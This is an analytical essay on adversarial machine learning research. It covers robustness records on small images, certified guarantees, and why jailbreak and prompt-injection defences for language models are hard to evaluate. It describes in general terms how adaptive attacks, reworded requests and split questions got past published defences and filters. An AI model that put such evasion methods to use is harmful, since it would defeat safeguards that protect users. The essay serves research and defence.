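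Six of the eight image collections that lacked hashes added them after the researchers contacted their maintainers. Three large collections released after the 2023 paper was public had no hashes, although the technology was old and familiar and their maintainers could have used it. This rough comparison suggests that the six would not have added hashes at that time without the research, and that direct contact mattered more than publication.

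Magika's developers had said publicly that they had not designed it to resist attack, but Gmail adopted it because it identified many file types more accurately. Google fixed the weakness only after Nasr and colleagues demonstrated a working attack. A criminal attack might also have prompted the fix, in which case the research made it happen sooner.

Suppose criminals had a 2% chance each month of finding and using the flaw, and the research brought the repair forward by a year. The chance that it prevented a criminal attack would be

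1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%

If the monthly chance were only 0.1%, the result would be about 1%. Nobody knows the real figure, but it may be low, given the evidence that criminals rarely use gradient-based attacks.

Anthropic would probably have built some kind of filter without academic papers on jailbreaks, because its safety policy committed it to limiting misuse and people were already sharing jailbreaks online. Published attacks are more likely to have affected how well the filter worked, since they supplied training examples and tests. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers generally improved when the training data included more kinds of altered text, which gives this explanation some support. A stronger test would be to train one classifier with the published attacks and another without them, and compare how well they resist new attacks.

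## Do results on simplified problems carry over to real systems?

Most research on adversarial examples has studied a much simpler problem than protecting Gmail or Claude. In that problem, an attacker may change each pixel of a small image only slightly. Researchers have not solved it after more than ten years, and many have moved on to language models, where even defining the problem is difficult.

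### The record on small pictures

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini presented his field's history to alignment researchers as a warning. He counted over 9,000 papers in ten years but saw very limited progress. This surprised him because there is essentially one way to attack an image classifier, which is to follow its gradient. Anyone who can train such a model can also attack it, and Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a new defence worked. Yet a leading security conference had just published a defence whose accuracy fell from 92% to 5% when he changed one character in the attack code its inventors had used to test it.

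One bad paper is weak evidence about a field, so Carlini also showed the best results on CIFAR-10. The record levelled off in the four years after 2020, although until then it had seemed to be rising in a straight line that would have reached about 90% by the time of his talk.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. In its main test, the attacker can change each of a picture's 3,072 numbers by up to 8 of 256 brightness levels. An ordinary network gets every picture wrong under these attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised the record to 74% of pictures classified correctly in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported almost 75% from their own run of AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial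 Robustness*.

| Year | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | An early adversarially trained network |
| Late 2020 | 65.87% | Leader on RobustBench |
| 2023 | 71.07% | Leader on RobustBench |
| 2024 | 74% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 2025 | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |

The record rose by 22 points in under three years, then by only 9 in more than four years. It seems to have changed little since. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) still listed the model by Bartoldson and colleagues as the leader on RobustBench. A month later, *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 models from that leaderboard, none newer than 2024. The leaderboard may lag behind new papers, but the best figure in 2026 appears to be about 75%.

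Progress on CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures in 100 classes, has also been slow. A 2023 model led an April 2026 copy of RobustBench with 42.67% robust accuracy. A 2024 paper had claimed 44.78%, but a further attack reduced its figure to 42.25%.

Robust models also lose less accuracy on ordinary pictures than they used to. The model by Wu and colleagues correctly classifies 95.76% of unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures, slightly more than the ordinary network that RobustBench listed in 2020. But the best ordinary networks have improved too, and now classify nearly all of them correctly.

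### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether more computation would make networks fully robust. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of computer-generated pictures of varying quality, then fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, regardless of network size or picture quality.

Even matching human performance looks impractical. The researchers' best model took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data and could be badly wrong, but it would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands for computation alone to be a realistic answer.

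They then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. In this small study, people also seemed to reach only about 90% accuracy, because roughly one attacked picture in ten no longer looked like its original class. The limit on each change is supposed to prevent this, but it sometimes fails on pictures this small.

A model that saw exactly as people do would therefore score about 90% on this test, so the remaining gap is closer to 15 points than 25. A model that scored 100% would be mislabeling some pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend counting an attack only if the altered picture still fits its label.

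### Necessary but not sufficient

Researchers usually claim, as Rando and colleagues do, that resisting small changes is necessary for a model to be secure, but not sufficient.

The claim depends on what the real attacker can do. Let S be the set of changes that the simplified problem allows and T the set open to the real attacker. If T includes everything in S, the attacker can use any attack that works in the simplified problem, so

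robust accuracy under T ≤ robust accuracy under S

If T leaves out part of S, a model could fail the simplified test and still withstand the real attacker.

When a website checks uploaded pictures for banned content, an attacker controls every pixel of the file and can make any change that keeps the content recognisable. Those changes include the small ones used in simplified tests, so a filter with 74% robust accuracy on such tests can do no better than 74% against an attacker who knows the model. It may do far worse, because the attacker can also recolour, rotate or partly cover the picture. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which defences trained on small changes failed against altered colours, simulated weather and printed patches.

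Even here, the condition is necessary only for the model. The website as a whole might still stop most banned pictures by blocking the accounts that upload them, as Facebook does with spam.

The claim fails for a camera in a car. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign cannot choose the value of each pixel that the camera records, because distance, angle and light all affect it. The linear classifier from the start shows how much this can matter. With full control of 10,000 pixels, an attacker who changed each by 0.02 lowered the score by 2, from +1.5 to −0.5. Now suppose the attacker can only change whole blocks of 10 by 10 pixels, because the camera blurs anything finer. If positive and negative weights are scattered at random, they mostly cancel within a block, leaving a total weight of about 0.08 on average, where full control would have given 1. The best attack on all 100 blocks lowers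 the score by only

0.02 × 0.08 × 100 = 0.16

The classifier fails the simplified test but withstands this attacker, who would have to change every pixel by about 0.19 to succeed. A real network may respond more strongly to coarse patterns, which would help the attacker.

The tests on four cars described earlier fit this account. Published sticker attacks failed in 28 of 30 tests, although nobody measured how the cars' models would do against small changes to each pixel. The two successes show that an attacker can do harm without precise control. But they came from attacks made for signs and cameras, so a designer would learn more from testing against such attacks than from a score on CIFAR-10.

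Carlini suggested in his talk that the field might have set itself too hard a problem by assuming an attacker who has the entire model and can alter any pixel. That criticism is reasonable for the car. For the website, the assumption about pixels is realistic, and the assumption about the model becomes realistic if its developer publishes the weights or an attacker trains a good substitute.

### Jailbreaks compared with altered pictures

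Rando and colleagues argue in a 2026 paper that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than they were for images, and warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. Jailbreaks are a good example of all three difficulties.

A program can check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, because the change to the image must be small and the resulting label wrong. Jailbreaks are harder to check because they succeed when the model produces something harmful, and nobody has formally defined "harmful". Early studies searched the model's answers for particular phrases. Later ones used another language model as a judge, but many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. People without expertise also struggle to judge whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

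Attacks on language models also have no natural limit. With pictures, it makes sense to limit how much the attacker can change the input, because the right answer depends on it. If the attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so researchers let the attacker type anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. But not every harmful output is interesting, since a model that repeats a harmful sentence on request gives the user nothing new.

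Jailbreaks are harder to solve because attackers and defenders can no longer rely on their best tools. Gradients are much less useful with text, which consists of separate words, and no formula measures how close an answer is to being harmful. Researchers instead aim for something they can measure, such as making the model begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, but the search is still slow and close to random. Defenders therefore have no strong automatic attack to test their defences or train against, so they mostly train on known attacks or add separate filters.

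A defence can also look better than it is if the same kind of software both protects the model and judges its answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 50 of 100 requests, and the judge detects 40 of them. If the defender adds a filter that works just like the judge, it blocks those 40, and the judge finds no harmful answers even though 10 still get through. Researchers also have to check that the defended model is still useful, since a model that refuses everything would be safe but useless. And when a company changes its model without announcing it, nobody can repeat earlier tests.

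Someone at Carlini's talk asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might, because a prompt of a thousand words gives the attacker far fewer possibilities than an image with a million continuous values. But he worried that no one knew how to check whether a language model's defence worked.

The difficulties differ across the six areas that Rando and colleagues examine. In prompt injection the goal is often clear, such as whether an assistant sends a forbidden email. In other areas, goals that used to be well defined no longer are. Researchers once tested whether a particular record had been in a model's training data, and could remove that record's influence exactly. But a language model may reproduce the plot of *Harry Potter* after training on encyclopaedia articles and reviews rather than the book, so it is unclear what counts as having trained on the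 book. Developers now also want to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge of biological weapons, while keeping closely related biology.

### Objections to the pessimistic view

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their own argument, including that the work has become harder because researchers have at last turned from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have invented a toy version of jailbreaking, for example by letting the attacker add only a fixed number of words, but mostly chose not to. This is a good answer to the criticism by Gilmer and colleagues that nobody was studying realistic attackers, but it does not help researchers measure whether a defence works. Without that, a researcher who works on a real problem may make no more progress than one who works on a toy problem.

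Another objection is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying pictures correctly, because a classifier must recognise guacamole and never label a cat as guacamole, while a language model only has to avoid harmful answers, such as instructions for building a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same knowledge in many ways, and that someone can split a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. Some new defences check the model's internal state for signs of a harmful answer. Researchers tried similar ways of detecting adversarial pictures, but later attacks defeated those detectors.

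Some companies aim only to make failures rare, by surrounding the model with filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Rando and colleagues agree that this has protected users, but they worry that outsiders cannot properly test a complicated, partly secret system. They add that in other kinds of security, flaws that researchers could not examine have led to serious breaches.

The objection that most directly contradicts the paper's title is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but distinguish average attacks from the worst case. If 10% of attempts succeeded against an older model and 1% succeed against its successor, the average success rate has fallen tenfold, but an attacker who can keep trying will still get through.

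Whether that counts as progress depends on what the defence is for. Many practitioners use an economic standard, under which making an attacker work ten times as hard is a real gain, and Anthropic's tests suggest that its filters have achieved a gain of this kind. That is not enough to protect a secret that must never leak. Rando and colleagues' claim that nobody can measure progress reliably is better supported than their claim that there has been none.

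### The case for smaller questions

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis in early 2025. They think current attacks on language models are weak mainly because the search methods are poor. They propose separating the work on search methods from the question of what "harmful" means, because researchers can improve the methods without first agreeing on a definition.

A simplified study might test only whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can recognise from a list. Or researchers could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a certain hidden input. Having planted this input, they would know that a successful attack exists and could compare search methods by how often each one finds it. Image researchers had a similar check. An attack that can change an image without limit should always fool a classifier, so a failure meant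 the test was faulty. Attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, so a tester can't tell whether the defence is good or the attack is weak.

They also ask academics to work on open models, which do not change between tests, and to build shared leaderboards. They see the proposal as a supplement to work on real products, and they expect universities to contribute most by producing reliable findings that companies can apply on a larger scale.

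Schwinn and colleagues give a fair account of why results on simplified problems might not carry over. Real attackers face a system of filters and monitoring, and a researcher who studies only the model may miss the system's weak point. Automatic attacks missed that simple rewordings of harmful requests, such as putting them politely, got past most leading models, and people later discovered this by trying things out. Models may also change so fast that a solution to a simplified problem is obsolete before anyone can use it. Finally, a filter can read both the question and the answer for meaning, a defense that wasn't available for pictures. Problems built around a slur list or a hidden key would be a poor way to study such filters.

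Research on CIFAR-10 already had everything that Schwinn and colleagues ask for: a precise goal, open models and a shared leaderboard. These let researchers identify false claims and see that progress had slowed, but they did not produce a solution or show that one would protect a product.

### What a guarantee covers

A proof of certified robustness covers every attack within its limit, so it seems to avoid the problem of weak tests. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that people may read too much into such a proof. It shows that the model's answer will stay the same under small changes to the input, but not that the answer is right or that nobody has already tampered with the input.

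In the linear example, the proof for the original image covered changes below 0.015 per pixel. After the attack, the image scores −0.5, and the same proof guarantees that no change below 0.005 per pixel will alter the now incorrect class. A defender cannot identify attacked images by their smaller guarantees, because an attacker who changes each pixel by 0.04 lowers the score to −2.5 and raises the guarantee for the wrong answer to 0.025, above the original image's 0.015.

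For deep networks, a common method is randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability p₁, the runner-up has probability p₂, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the answer cannot change while the total size of the change stays below

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

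Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations, so 90% becomes +1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. With σ = 0.25 and those two probabilities, r is 0.32. The defender estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. The formula doesn't depend on the true class, so a network that labels 90% of the noisy copies "guacamole" gets the same guarantee whether the picture shows guacamole or a cat.

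The guarantee also covers only changes whose total size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is within a limit of 0.32. If a change is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, each number can change by about 1.5 brightness levels, less than a fifth of what RobustBench's main test allows. A small rotation can easily exceed the limit, although a person would hardly notice it.

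Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the guarantees learns where to search, so only trusted people should have access to them. They also worry about "security theater", in which a company sees the word "guaranteed" and neglects other protections. They accept that even a partial guarantee is better than none in principle, but think complacency is likely to outweigh the benefit. That prediction depends on what researchers tell companies. Even if it is wrong, the mathematical point remains that a guarantee is useful for security when the defender knows that the original input was genuine and that the attacker must stay within the stated limit.

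Cullen and colleagues want researchers to work from particular applications, compare the resources that different methods need, and publish their code. Schwinn and colleagues want problems that are easier to measure. The two proposals address different failures because language-model research often lacks a clear measure, while certification has a clear one that may not match what an attacker does.

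### Twelve defences under stronger attack

A fixed list of known jailbreaks is also a simplified problem. Tests against such a list are easy to run and repeat, and many developers of defences for language models have used them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) checked whether the results held against attackers who adapted to each defence.

Researchers tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences against prompt injection, the success rate was as low as 1% with a standard list of fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. In a separate competition with over 500 participants, the participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in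 none.

This is the clearest evidence that a good result on a simplified test of a language model may not carry over even to a harder test of the same defence. The figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because each faced a different test. The researchers also used a lot of computing power and attacked each defence separately. Someone attacking a product would usually have less time and face several defences at once, so the success rates don't show how often criminals would succeed.

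The study partly resolves Carlini's doubt about whether anyone could check such defences. It shows that a capable team can prove a defence is bad, though failing to break one would still prove little. The study is also a partial exception to Schwinn and colleagues' prediction that the cost would keep most outsiders from re-testing language-model defences. The team did re-test them, but it included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most universities could not easily repeat the work.

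Two members of that team, Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also wrote the 2026 paper with Rando, so the talk, the position paper and the experiment are not three independent judgments. The experiment is the strongest evidence of the three because its success rates do not depend on anyone's opinion of the field.

### A test of whether the simple problem pays off

Nobody seems to have shown that a better score on a simplified problem leads to fewer successful attacks on a product. Researchers could test this by building the same upload filter around each of 20 models with similar ordinary accuracy but different robust accuracy. Separate teams of attackers, paid for each success and free to use any method, would attack the filters without knowing the models' scores. If attackers consistently needed more time or money to beat the models with higher scores, results on the simplified problem would have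 predicted something useful. If the scores made no difference, that would be good evidence against using the simplified problem to choose defences, at least for filters of this kind.

A company could go further by testing a defence on live traffic. It would randomly send half of all uploads to a model trained on the simplified problem and half to an ordinary model, keeping every other protection the same. Suppose 10% of attacks get past the ordinary model and 5% get past the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the company would need about 430 attacks on each model. It would also have to find the attacks that succeeded, perhaps by checking a random sample of accepted uploads, and count the honest users each model wrongly blocked.

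For language models, researchers could rank search methods by how often they find the hidden key that Schwinn and colleagues propose, then check whether the highest-ranked methods also find the most jailbreaks in a real assistant. They should publish the ranking before running the second test, so that they cannot choose the comparison that suits them.

Google's work on Magika, the file-type model in Gmail, is the closest thing so far to a test of whether these results carry over. A published attack worked against Magika, but adversarial training, the best defence to come out of research on small images, made the model much less accurate on ordinary files.
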